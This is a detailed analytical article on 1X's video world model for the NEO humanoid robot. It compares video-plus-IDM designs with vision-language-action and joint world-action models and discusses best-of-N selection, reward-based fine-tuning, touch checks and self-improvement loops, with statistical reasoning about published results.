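1X writes that pretraining on single-camera video can leave 1XWM weak at judging three-dimensional space, even after training on NEO's recordings. NEO then undershoots or overshoots even when the generated video "succeeds". 1X says that training on NEO's recordings "significantly reduces" depth errors, but gives no figure. To address the remaining weakness, it suggests adding depth or stereo information to the model.

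1X does not describe a design. Measuring the distance to the orange before NEO moves would help only with the starting frame. The model generates the rest of the clip, so it would also have to generate depth or a second camera view for those frames. *DepthWorld* (2026) extends a video model to predict depth together with colour. The researchers trained it on DROID, a collection of robot recordings from stereo cameras, but first had to recalculate the camera positions and scene distances because the data supplied with DROID was not accurate enough. Most internet video comes from a single camera, so 1X could not get measured depth from it and might need more robot recordings.

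Zhao and colleagues measured how much depth errors can matter. They tracked points on the robot's hand in reference recordings of their simulated tasks, then replayed the resulting movements. With exact depth from the simulator, 98.1% of the replays succeeded. When a model estimated the depth from the same recordings, success fell to 60.4%. On tasks with several objects, it fell from 95.2% to 38.1%, probably because the robot has to get more than one distance right. Using generated videos instead of the recordings reduced success further, to 16.5% with the best model. 1X's IDM works differently and has learned from recordings of NEO itself, so depth errors may affect it less.

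### Choosing the best of eight videos

One remedy for bad generated videos is to generate several and carry out only the best. When 1X tried this on the tissue task, NEO succeeded in 30% of attempts with one generated video and 45% with the best of eight. 1X says that a person can choose the video and that a vision-language model could automate the choice, but doesn't say how the best video was chosen in this test.

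The improvement is smaller than it could have been. If each video had an independent 30% chance of working, and a perfect judge always picked one that would work whenever there was one, NEO would succeed in

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$$

of attempts. There are two simple explanations for the gap between 94% and 45%, and both fit 1X's figures.

Videos generated from the same starting position may all fail together. Suppose that no video works in 55% of starting positions, perhaps because the tissue is at an awkward angle, and that each video has a two-thirds chance of working in the other 45%. A single video then works 0.45 × 2/3 = 30% of the time. With eight videos, if a working one is always chosen when there is one, NEO succeeds just under 45% of the time.

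Alternatively, the judge may recognise only obvious mistakes. Suppose a third of the videos are plainly wrong, like the one with the tissue box, and never work. 1X did find success rates close to zero when NEO carried out bad videos. The other two-thirds look equally good, but only 45% work. A single video again succeeds 2/3 × 0.45 = 30% of the time. Among eight videos there is almost always a good-looking one, and choosing it raises the success rate to about 45%.

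1X could distinguish between these explanations by having NEO carry out all eight videos from the same starting position, with someone resetting the tissue box each time. All eight would fail in 55% of positions if the videos fail together as in the example, but in only about 6% if the judge is the problem. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the outcome of every candidate is known. It calculates the success rate for every possible group of two, three or more candidates, so one set of attempts shows how much each additional video helps.

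If one attempt at a robot task fails, others may still succeed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports simulated tests in which OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, put moka pots on a stove in 26.4% of single attempts. At least one of eight attempts succeeded 86.5% of the time, close to the 91% expected if the attempts were independent. 1X's eight videos may be less independent because they all start from the same image of a real scene. If the model gets the distance to the tissue wrong in one video, it may do so in all eight.

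All of this assumes that choosing among eight videos helped, which is uncertain. 1X does not state the number of attempts in its text. It cannot have been 30 for the eight-video result, because 45% of 30 is 13.5. The smallest number that fits both percentages exactly is 20, which would mean successes rose from 6 to 9. With 20 attempts per setting, the 15-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points, and chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in five. It would take about 80 attempts per setting for the same difference to reach two standard errors.

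Readers can check the number of attempts from the chart's error bars, which show one standard error, using $n = \hat p(1-\hat p)/\mathrm{SE}^2$. For the 30% result, a bar extending 10 points above and below would mean about 21 attempts, and one extending 5 points would mean about 84.

### Can a judge tell which video will work?

A vision-language model judging real robot footage tends to miss successes more often than it accepts failures. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 classified 100 real clips, half of them successes. It correctly rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. If it were equally accurate on generated videos, and the eight videos were independent, using it to choose one would raise the success rate on the tissue task from 30% to about 69%. It would probably be less accurate in practice, because a real clip of a failed grasp shows the failure, while a generated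 clip may show a perfect success that NEO cannot reproduce.

Findings also differ on whether better-looking videos work better on robots. 1X sees a connection, and *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) found that success on a real robot correlated with its scores for video quality. But when Zhao and colleagues had two vision-language models rate physical plausibility, the ratings had almost no correlation with success (−0.03).

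The question the judge was asked may explain part of this disagreement. Four people also rated the same models' videos on how well they expected the robot to do. Across the study's 11 model versions, the published averages of these ratings correlate with success at about 0.88. People could apparently recognise which video models were better for robots. This does not show that they could pick the best of eight videos from a single model, as the tissue task requires.

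### EVA: training the video model with an IDM

Generating eight videos takes much more computation than generating one, so it would be better if the model made fewer bad videos in the first place. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, present a method for this called EVA. It starts with a 14-billion-parameter video model that has already trained on robot recordings. For each starting image and instruction, the model generates eight videos, and an IDM converts them into joint commands. A program then gives each video a reward:

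$$R = -\big(\lambda_j P_j + \lambda_\alpha P_\alpha + \lambda_v P_{\text{vel}} + \lambda_a P_{\text{acc}}\big)$$

- $P_\alpha$ is a penalty for acceleration, and $P_j$ is a penalty for jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes.
- $P_{\text{vel}}$ and $P_{\text{acc}}$ are penalties for exceeding the robot's limits on speed and acceleration.
- Each $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how much its penalty counts.

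If the commands for an elbow are 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees, the elbow moves by 2 degrees at every step, so there is no acceleration to penalise. If they are 10, 15, 11 and 16 degrees, the elbow starts and ends in the same places but jumps back and forth, so the reward is lower. Training then makes the model more likely to generate videos that scored above the average of their group of eight, and no robot has to move during this training.

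| Test | Before EVA | After EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with plausible arm movement | 70.5% | 91.4% |
| Videos with plausible contact between robot and objects | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Videos that followed the instruction | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Success on 21 simulated tasks | 45.8% | 52.3% |

Human raters, who did not know which model had made each video, saw the largest improvement in arm movement, which the reward measures most directly. They saw a much smaller improvement in contact and none in following instructions. Task success rose by 6.5 percentage points. The gain was nearly as large, from 43.5% to 49.7%, with a different IDM that was not used in the training, so the video model had not just learned to exploit errors in one IDM. Success also improved on a real two-armed robot.

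Wang and colleagues compared EVA with choosing among several videos on three of the simulated tasks. The original model succeeded in 53.0% of attempts. Generating four videos and choosing the one with the highest reward raised this to 63.3%, and EVA reached 65.0% with a single video. Smoothing the original model's actions did not help (51.7%), probably because smoothing cannot repair a movement that was wrong in the video.

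1X already uses measurements from its IDM to reject impossible movements, and EVA would let the video model learn from the same kind of measurement. EVA would help mainly with distorted or jerky arms. The reward is still high if NEO's hand moves smoothly to a point 3 cm in front of the orange, or smoothly lifts the tissue box. When Wang and colleagues trained their video model for too long, it began to generate nearly motionless robots and incorrect contacts, which also earned high rewards. They limited how far the model could change and stopped training before the videos visibly deteriorated.

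### VeriTouch: checking touch as well as video

A phantom grasp is hard to detect in a video because the fingers hide where they touch the object. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team from EVA's, addresses this with a model that generates touch signals together with video from two cameras. These signals represent how the soft surfaces of two sensors on the robot's gripper would deform.

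The system checks each generated sequence before an IDM extracts the actions. A vision-language model, trained on about 900 videos that people had rated, assesses whether the robot follows the instruction and whether the video is physically plausible. Three further checks concern touch:

- The contact in the touch signals must occur at the same time as the contact in the video.
- The signals must resemble readings from real sensors.
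- The estimated force must suit the task. Picking up an egg, for example, should take less force than pressing in a charger.

Like DreamGen, VeriTouch trains other policies on the sequences that pass, rather than running them directly on a robot. The researchers trained four policies for five real tasks, including picking up an egg and erasing a whiteboard.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
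| Real demonstrations only | 19.4% |
| Real demonstrations and unchecked generated data | 22.9% |
| Real demonstrations and checked generated data | 33.8% |

Each average covers 600 attempts. The gain from unchecked data is small enough to be due to chance, but the gain from checked data is not. The same video model and IDM produced both sets of generated data, so most of the improvement came from checking.

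The researchers tested one policy with each level of checking to separate the effects of the visual and touch checks. It succeeded in 33.3% of attempts with unchecked data, 43.3% with visual checks only and 51.7% with both. The gain from adding touch checks is less certain, given 150 attempts per version. Most of that gain came from erasing the whiteboard, where success rose from 23.3% to 45.0%. Erasing depends on pressure, which the visual checks cannot measure, while picking up a chip did not improve with the touch checks.

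The system's IDM was also accurate. When the robot replayed actions that the IDM had recovered from real recordings, 94% of attempts succeeded, compared with 84% for EVA's IDM and 74% for DreamGen's. Most of the remaining failures in the generated data therefore probably came from the generated sequences rather than the IDM.

The touch signals are generated too, so they cannot be used to tell how a real object will respond. If the model wrongly predicts a firm grip in both the video and the touch signals, the two will agree and the sequence may pass the check. 1XWM generates only video, so 1X would need recordings from touch sensors to train a similar check. NEO would also have to wait for the check to finish before moving, whereas VeriTouch can discard a bad sequence long before any robot uses it.

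## How does this design compare with other ways of controlling a robot?

Engineers could use any of three designs to get a robot to put an orange in a lunch box. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs arm and finger commands directly. 1XWM first generates a video clip, and its inverse dynamics model (IDM) recovers the commands from it. A joint model generates the clip and the commands together in one network. Joint models are also called world action models, but some researchers use that term for designs like 1X's too.

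The two video-based designs divide up the same problem. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write it in a form that simplifies to

$$p(v, a \mid o, c) = p(v \mid o, c)\; p(a \mid v, o)$$

where $o$ is what the robot's cameras have recorded so far, $c$ is the request, $v$ is the future video and $a$ is the series of actions. 1XWM has a separate model for each factor on the right, and 1X trained the two on different data. DreamZero, the joint model that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, has one network for the whole left side. A VLA estimates $p(a \mid o, c)$ and leaves $v$ out, so it produces no picture of the orange in the box.

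The table compares the designs on this request. The times for VLAs and joint models come from *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

| | VLA | Video model and separate IDM (1XWM) | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Arm and finger commands | A clip of NEO moving the orange, then commands | A clip and commands together |
| What it learns from video | Little in the basic design, which starts from images and text | How people, objects and NEO move | The same, for its own robot |
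| Robot data | Demonstrations with recorded commands, often thousands of hours | Some video of the robot at work, and any recorded movement for the IDM | Recordings of useful tasks with both video and commands |
| Time to compute a plan | 0.06 to 0.2 seconds | 12 seconds in January 2026 | Usually 0.3 to 1.2 seconds, up to 5 with the largest video model |
| What engineers can inspect | The planned arm movement, but no prediction of what happens to the orange | The clip and the commands, one after the other | The clip and the commands, which may disagree |

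### What more robot data does for a VLA

1X says that VLAs need tens of thousands of hours of robot data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA on recordings of people operating nine kinds of two-armed robot, increasing the data in stages from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The success rate on 25 test tasks with three kinds of robot rose as they added data, and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours.

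This supports 1X's view that VLAs need a lot of robot data. It also suggests that a company that can afford more data should get a better VLA, which weakens the case for abandoning VLAs.

The success rates were still low on a larger test of 100 tasks and four kinds of robot. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 130 demonstrations per task, then gave it 15 attempts at each task on each robot. The best version of LingBot-VLA completed every step within three minutes in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 13.0% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 15.6% of attempts on a two-legged humanoid, although the researchers kept the robot's base and waist still. The tasks were deliberately varied, and about half of their elementary actions were not among the 100 most common in the training data.

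1X had NEO iron a shirt even though NEO's recordings contained no ironing. A VLA that fails five times out of six after 130 demonstrations of a task would probably do worse with none.

VLA developers have also begun to use video. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) presents LingBot-VLA 2.0, which was trained on about 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of egocentric human video. It was also trained to predict aspects of the future scene, so its training includes some of the prediction that 1X says VLAs lack.

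### Vidarc: a separate IDM that looks again

The January version of 1XWM plans five seconds of movement from one image, but a system with a separate IDM can also check new camera images more often. *Vidarc* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an IDM in a closed loop. Its video model generates a few frames, the IDM converts them into joint positions, and the robot moves. The software then replaces the generated frames in the video model's memory with real ones from the cameras, so the next frames continue from what actually happened.

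The video model has 5 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained it on about a million recordings of people and robots, then fine-tuned it on 2,307 recordings of a two-armed robot called Aloha. They compared it with π0.5 and with Vidar, their earlier system, which generates a long video before the robot moves.

| Test on the real robot | π0.5 | Vidar | Vidarc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 48% | 72% | 72% |
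| Unfamiliar tasks | 28% | 44% | 56% |
| Someone moves the target object during the attempt | 48% | 0% | 40% |

The last row matters most for 1XWM. Vidar failed every time someone moved the object, and NEO would probably do no better if someone slid the lunch box along the counter. Vidarc recovered in 40% of attempts. The percentages are consistent with 25 attempts per test, so Vidarc's lead over Vidar (10 successes against none) is very unlikely to be chance, but π0.5's lead over Vidarc (12 against 10) could easily be. In a simulated experiment that isolated the effect of feedback, Vidarc's average success on 14 tasks fell from 80.7% to 66.8% without new camera images.

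Vidarc is still slow. In a speed test on one GPU, it took 3.0 seconds to prepare each 0.8 seconds of movement. Vidar took 34.3 seconds before it could start, and π0.5 took 0.5 seconds. Vidarc can correct for a lunch box after someone has moved it to a new place, but it could not keep up with one that was still sliding.

### DreamZero: video and actions in one network

DreamZero starts from a 14-billion-parameter Wan video model, the same size as 1X's backbone. Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of the AgiBot G1, a wheeled, two-armed robot that people operated remotely in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and offices. Training uses flow matching, as in other video models, but each example contains a clip and its commands, and the network has to recover both from noise. At run time, DreamZero generates 1.6 seconds of video and 48 commands at once. As in Vidarc,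 real images then replace the generated ones in its memory.

The researchers compared DreamZero with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA VLA. Both VLAs had already learned from thousands of hours of data from various robots, and the researchers trained them further on the same 500 hours. Each model had 80 attempts at ten tasks from the training data and 80 at ten new ones, all in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects.

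| Average progress through the task | Best VLA | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data, such as folding shirts | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| New tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces | 16.3% | 39.5% |

These figures include credit for partly finished tasks, so they are higher than success rates would be. In a separate test with a single Franka arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on new tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5.

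DreamZero's advantage was also smaller on tasks with plenty of demonstrations. After training on 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, the pretrained VLAs did about as well as DreamZero. DreamZero remained clearly ahead at packing fruit, which had 12 hours of demonstrations. Video prediction therefore seems to help most with tasks that nobody has demonstrated on the robot, which are the ones 1X wants NEO to handle.

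### Newer joint models

Most joint models start from a video generator built to make films or clips. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor foundation, because such a generator learns to reproduce appearances and may lose some of its general knowledge when engineers adapt it to robots. The paper's model, LingBot-VA 2.0, learns video and actions together from the start.

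Internet video has no motor commands, so the researchers replace them with "latent actions". For two successive frames, both compressed into latents $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, one network condenses the change into a short code, and another has to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

$$\ell_t = q(z_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, \ell_t)$$

The code $\ell_t$ is too small to hold the whole later frame, so it has to describe what changed. If a video shows a hand lifting an orange, the code might represent the upward movement. The network $q$ is a kind of IDM, but it learns without robot data, and it outputs a code that the model must later learn to connect to a particular robot's commands.

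Zhang and colleagues report that LingBot-VA 2.0 can adapt to a task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and outperforms π0.5 in both simulated and real-world tests. They give a peak execution frequency of 225 Hz, but this doesn't mean the model makes 225 new plans a second. DreamZero, for example, makes about seven plans a second, while its robot carries out 30 commands a second.

Companies that make video generators have also started building models for robots. Runway's *Praxis-1*, from November 2026, is a world action model that applies the company's video pretraining to real robots. Runway has released the model's weights, so other laboratories can test it on robots and tasks they choose.

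### Reasons to keep the two models apart

With separate models, 1X can improve one without rebuilding the other. If a better video model appears, engineers have to fine-tune it on recordings of NEO, but they can keep the IDM. When Feng and colleagues moved from Vidar to Vidarc, they changed the video model but kept the IDM, and average success on the real robot rose from 39% to 56%. With a joint model, they would have had to train the new network to produce actions as well.

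A better video model could greatly improve a robot's performance. When Ye and colleagues compared two sizes of DreamZero on simple picking and placing, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 50% progress and the 5-billion-parameter version averaged 21%. The smaller version more often generated scenes that did not match reality, and the robot acted on them.

The IDM can also learn from recordings in which the robot does nothing useful, such as 1X's random play. This may matter more for NEO than for most robots because NEO has many finger joints, and Ye and colleagues expect robots with many joints to need more data before a model can infer their movements accurately. They also expect humanlike robots to benefit more from human video, which would help NEO under either design.

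However, joint models do not always need a large set of demonstrations. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a different two-armed robot, called YAM, with only 30 minutes of recordings, and it could then follow instructions involving objects that were not in those recordings. They also trained DreamZero on video without recorded actions. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks raised the AgiBot's average progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. The published standard errors imply that this 16-point gain is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Still, the experiment shows that engineers can use human video without a separate IDM.

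1X's design lets a person watch the clip before NEO moves, which is its clearest advantage for an owner. If the clip shows NEO picking up the lunch box instead of the orange, the person can stop the attempt. The person may still miss depth errors, and has time to watch only because NEO plans slowly. DreamZero makes seven plans a second, too many for anyone to approve, although engineers could study the clips afterwards. With a VLA, software could draw the planned arm movement over the camera image, but it couldn't show what would happen to the orange, because the VLA doesn't predict that.

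### Where the delay comes from

The IDM accounts for only one second of 1XWM's 12-second delay. Generating the video takes the rest, and a joint model has to do that too, so the delay is not a strong argument against separate models. Before optimisation, the joint model DreamZero needed about 5.7 seconds on one GPU for 1.6 seconds of movement, or 3.6 seconds of computing per second of movement. 1XWM needed 2.4 seconds per second of movement, though on several GPUs.

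Ye and colleagues reduced DreamZero's time to 0.15 seconds with two NVIDIA GB200 chips. They let the robot continue its current plan while DreamZero prepared the next one, split the computation between the chips, reused intermediate results and stored numbers less precisely. 1X could use most of these methods without merging its models.

One of DreamZero's shortcuts suits a joint model better than it suits 1X's design. A version of DreamZero trained to produce finished commands while its video is still mostly noise needs one denoising step instead of four. On table clearing, average progress was 83% with four steps and 74% with one. Without this training, a single step gave only 52%. 1X's IDM compares finished frames, so it cannot work from a half-generated video in this way.

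Separate models can also pass errors from one to the next. Suppose 70% of clips were good enough to follow, and the IDM converted 80% of those correctly. NEO would succeed in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of attempts. 1X trained its IDM separately, so the video model didn't learn from mistakes in the recovered commands. In a joint model, errors in the commands also change the video-generating network during training. That network can also use information that isn't in the clip. For example, DreamZero receives the robot's joint positions, which could help when an elbow is out of view. 1X describes an IDM that works only from frames.

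A jointly trained model can still fail because its generated video is wrong. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the video, and that the robot generally did what the video showed, even when the video was wrong. If the same is true of NEO, merging the two models would fix only a minority of its failures.

Both video-based designs also take more computation to train than a VLA. NVIDIA estimates that a VLA processes about a tenth as many tokens (the small pieces into which models divide their input) for each example. It also roughly estimates that pretraining a 14-billion-parameter video model and turning it into a robot policy takes about seven times as much computation as training a small VLA from scratch. Companies that start from an openly available video model avoid most of this computation.

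### Can anyone say which design works best?

The success rates above cannot be used to rank the designs, because the robots, tasks and training data were different. Even a single model, π0.5, succeeded in 13% of attempts in the 100-task test by Wu and colleagues, 41% in the real-robot test by Feng and colleagues, and 97% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. That range is larger than most of the differences between designs.

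RoboArena offers a fairer comparison of VLAs and joint models, because laboratories test the policies on the same type of real robot arm. NVIDIA, which developed DreamZero, reports that in April 2026 DreamZero scored 1750 and π0.5 scored 1622. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale from chess, DreamZero would win about two out of three direct comparisons. NVIDIA does not consider this proof that joint models are the better choice.

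In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared separate and joint prediction in a controlled experiment. They built several versions of one policy from the same 5-billion-parameter Wan model and trained them on the same data. One version generated video and actions together, and another generated the video first and then inferred the actions from it. A third learned to predict video during training but skipped this step at run time, and a fourth never learned to predict video.

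| Version | RoboTwin (simulated two-armed tasks) | LIBERO (simulated tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Video prediction only in training | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| No video prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Predicting video first and predicting it jointly worked about equally well. The video-first version scored slightly higher on RoboTwin because of one of the 50 tasks, opening a microwave, where it succeeded 53.5% of the time and the joint version 8.5%. Without that task, the joint version would be slightly ahead.

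The researchers also trained the four versions on 60 hours of demonstrations and tested them on a real two-armed robot folding towels. The video-first version succeeded most often but was also the slowest, taking 0.81 seconds per plan compared with 0.19 for the version that skipped video at run time. The version that never learned to predict video succeeded only 10% of the time. A pretrained π0.5 did better than all four, which again suggests that VLAs are strong when there are many demonstrations of the task.

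This comparison tests the order of prediction more than 1X's full design. Yuan and colleagues trained the video model and the part that inferred actions on the same demonstrations, and the two shared information throughout. 1X's IDM receives only frames and was trained on 400 hours of unfiltered recordings. A direct test would compare a joint model with a fully separate IDM on the same robot, with the same hours of data.

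Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster-WAM* that predicting the future at run time matters much more in unfamiliar conditions. They trained similar policies on LIBERO, then changed the camera angle, lighting, background and other conditions. The success rate of the policy that skipped prediction at run time fell from 97.6% to 49.1%, while that of the joint policy fell from 98.5% to 66.3%. Their own model reached 73.6% under the changed conditions, compared with 51.0% for an otherwise identical version without information about the future.

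That supports 1X's decision to predict the future for each new request, since every home is unfamiliar in some way. But *Faster-WAM* gets this benefit without generating a finished video. The video network processes the current image and a block of noise once, and the action network uses the intermediate results. Producing a plan takes about a quarter of a second, but there is no video for a person to check before the robot moves.

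## Can NEO improve from its own experience?

1X ended its January post with a plan for NEO to learn from its own attempts, and wrote that "NEO can only improve from here". It did not report completing a round of this learning, in which NEO practises a task, engineers retrain the model on the recordings, and NEO then does the task better. In January, 1X had some of what it needs for such a round, and it has added more since.

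### How the loop would work

1X calls the process a flywheel and names its parts as exploration, evaluation and policy refinement. It gives no further detail, but for a request like "open the sliding door" the process would probably go like this:

1. NEO attempts the task without an operator and records its camera images and joint commands. Each generated video starts from different random noise, so the attempts vary and some work better than others.
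2. A person or a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers fine-tune the video model, mainly on the successes. The IDM can learn from all the recordings.
4. NEO tries again with the new model. If it succeeds more often, the next round produces more good recordings.

Other kinds of policy could go through the same steps, but 1X hopes to avoid relying on expert demonstrations. 1XWM had some success at ironing without any, so NEO could start practising straight away.

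### Why some success is necessary

The simplest way to learn from attempts is to train only on the ones that worked:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the model's ordinary training error on recording $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If every attempt fails, the loss is zero whatever the parameters $\theta$ are, so training doesn't change them. Comparing attempts with each other doesn't solve this. EVA, for example, favours videos that score above their group's average, but if all eight videos in a group score zero, none is above average.

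The next table shows how long it would take to collect ten successes if each attempt takes 17 seconds, as in January, and someone needs another 30 seconds to put everything back.

| True success rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Average number of attempts for 10 successes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 13 hours |
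| 0% | 0 | No number is enough | No limit |

NEO failed all 30 attempts at pouring cereal, which fits either of the last two rows. If its true success rate is 1%, more practice would eventually produce some good recordings. If the rate is zero, 1X would need a demonstration, a better model, or a scoring system that gives credit for partial progress, such as picking up the box and tilting it.

Choosing among several generated videos could help NEO collect good recordings faster. If the improvement on the tissue task was real, 100 attempts would give 45 good recordings instead of 30, though the server would have to generate eight times as many videos.

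Failures can also teach a model what doesn't work, as long as the captions are accurate. If a recording of NEO missing a mug has the caption "grab the mug", the video model will learn that missing is one way to grab a mug. With the caption "reach for the mug and miss", it can learn what a miss looks like without confusing it with a success.

Even many successes don't guarantee improvement. NEO will succeed most often in easy situations, so most recordings of successes will come from those. If NEO can only open doors with chest-high handles, the next model may get better at those doors without improving at others, and it could even get worse at the others.

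### What the loop needs

| Requirement | What 1X has shown | What 1X has not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Some success at many tasks | Successes at six of eight tasks | Results on a broad sample of owners' requests |
| A reliable judge | A 2025 model that predicts success or failure | An automatic judge of NEO's finished attempts at household tasks |
| Resets between attempts | Tests with resets by people | NEO restoring a scene by itself |
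| Safe attempts | A soft body, and hands that yield when something hits them | How often unsupervised attempts cause damage |
| Enough robots | A factory in production | How many robots practise without an operator |

The judge has to be especially accurate on tasks where NEO usually fails. In the *OSCAR* test, GPT-5 accepted 66% of real successes and rejected 90% of failures. Suppose NEO makes 100 attempts at a task with a 10% success rate. A judge like this would accept about 7 of the 10 successes, but also 9 of the 90 failures, so more than half of the accepted recordings would show failures. At a 50% success rate, it would accept 33 successes and 5 failures, so 87% of the accepted recordings would show successes. To raise that share to 90% on the harder task while still accepting 66% of successes, the judge would have to reject about 99% of failures.

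Resets take time and usually a person. In a 2025 test, 1X had EVE drop objects into a station for ten minutes at a time, and reset the object if the robot missed three grasps in a row or got stuck. The company scored each policy with this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes} - 3 \times \text{resets} + 0.3 \times \text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

With 24 successes and 2 resets in 40 attempts, the score is (24 − 6 + 12) / 40 = 0.75. Without the resets it would be 0.9, so each reset lowers the score as much as three successes raise it.

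Some laboratories have automated this work. 1X cites AutoEval, a system that resets and scores up to about 850 attempts a day. It works only in fixed tabletop scenes and has to pause to let the motors cool. Household chores are harder to reset, since someone has to crumple the ironed shirt again or put the cereal back in its box.

Homes do provide their own resets, because dishes get dirty every day. If 1,000 robots each tried to scrub one dish a day with a 10% success rate, they would collect 100 successes a day, but they would also fail 900 times in their owners' kitchens. NEO's soft body makes those failures less dangerous to people, but the robot could still knock over a glass and break it.

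### What 1X learned from failures in 2025

1X's best evidence that robots' own attempts are useful comes from its June 2025 report on the world model it built for testing policies. 1X examined several kinds of training data, including teleoperation, random play and human video. It found that on-policy data (recordings of robots acting under their own policies) most improved the model's predictions of whether an attempt would succeed.

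The failures in these recordings were critical, because without them the model's predictions were too optimistic. In the videos it generated, objects shifted into positions that made them easier to handle. The model was also wrong about how close a gripper had to be to grasp something and how much obstacles would get in the way. Failures that operators staged had obvious biases, so they didn't help the model identify difficult failures. A person pretending to miss a cup probably misses it differently from a policy that fails to pick it up.

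Some of this optimism comes from how 1X trained the model. The company gave the last frame of each attempt a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure, and gave earlier frames values closer to zero. A model trained only on successful attempts receives no negative values, so it doesn't learn to predict them.

In the main experiment, 1X trained the model on between 10% and 100% of its recordings of two tasks. One was EVE's object-dropping task. The other required NEO to pull out an air fryer's tray, drop an object in and push the tray back. Each set contained a balance of successes and failures. The model's predictions became more accurate as the sets grew. With little data, it predicted that NEO would pull the whole air fryer off the counter, but with more, it predicted that the tray would slide out of its base.

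This experiment shows that more data helped, but it doesn't show that autonomous failures helped most. 1X collected the recordings from both operators and autonomous policies, and published no comparison that changed only the source or the share of failures. It also gives no figures for its finding about autonomous failures. The experiment measured how well a model predicts outcomes, which is different from how well NEO acts.

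The finding may still help explain why the January system's videos were sometimes too optimistic about depth and success. 1X fine-tuned the video model mainly on high-quality recordings, and a lack of failures in the training data could be one reason, although 1X does not make this connection.

1X also proposed saving every situation in which a robot fails in someone's home and using the world model to test new policies on it. If NEO couldn't use an unfamiliar coffee maker, engineers could test a new policy on that task without returning to the kitchen. But the 2025 model was poor at predicting interactions with objects missing from its training data, so the test would be least reliable if that data included no recordings of the coffee maker.

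### The World Model Lab

In June 2026, 1X founded the World Model Lab to train its own video models from scratch. Sam Sinha, who worked on image and video generation at Luma AI, leads the lab. Its thesis is that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem", meaning that a model should learn from robot data from the beginning of training rather than only at the end.

The January system is a general video model further trained on comparatively small amounts of human and robot video. The lab plans to pretrain on internet video, first-person human video, simulation, recordings of operator-controlled robots and recordings of NEO acting autonomously. Robots in the real world would then collect more data and improve through reinforcement learning. NEO's experience would therefore help train the underlying video model instead of only adjusting a finished one.

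1X's emphasis has changed considerably. In January, it said that one strength of 1XWM was handling new tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data. Five months later, it called data the only lasting advantage a company can have in this field, and included operators' recordings among the data it needs. The two positions are compatible if internet video is enough for occasional success but reliability requires robot data. 1X has not published results that test this.

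A result from Figure, a competing humanoid robot company, gives some support for investing in pretraining. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes Figure's September 2026 post about a test in 30 homes its robot had never been in. Pretraining on human video raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, and Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. However, Figure compared its pretrained model with one trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show that building a video model is better than fine-tuning an existing one.

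1X's announcement gives no model size, amount of data or completion date.

### New hands

*NEO's Hands* (2026), published on 9 July, describes the design of the robot's new hands. Of their 25 degrees of freedom, 22 are in the fingers and palm and three are in the wrist. The motors drive the fingers through low gear ratios, about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with the 100:1 or 200:1 that 1X says is common in robot hands. The lower ratios reduce friction, so a push on a fingertip reaches the motor and the hand can measure it. Sensors in the skin measure pressure, the location of contact, and the sideways force that changes when an object starts to slip.

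Touch sensors could make it easier to judge NEO's attempts. If the fingers close on air behind a cereal box, the camera may not show it, but the sensors will register no contact. 1X goes further and writes that every grasp "arrives pre-labeled". But those labels describe force and contact, not whether NEO did what someone asked. If NEO picks up the tissue box instead of pulling out a tissue, the sensors will still record a firm grasp.

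1X does not explain how 1XWM adapts to the new hands. Neither the January video model nor its IDM can use touch. If the new hands look different from those in NEO's earlier recordings, the video model will probably need new footage. The IDM will need new recordings too if the joints or their commands have changed.

1X lists pouring tea from a kettle among the things NEO can do with the hands. It does not say whether 1XWM, another model or an operator controlled them, or how many attempts it took, so the example does not show whether 1XWM has improved since its 30 failed attempts to pour cereal in January.

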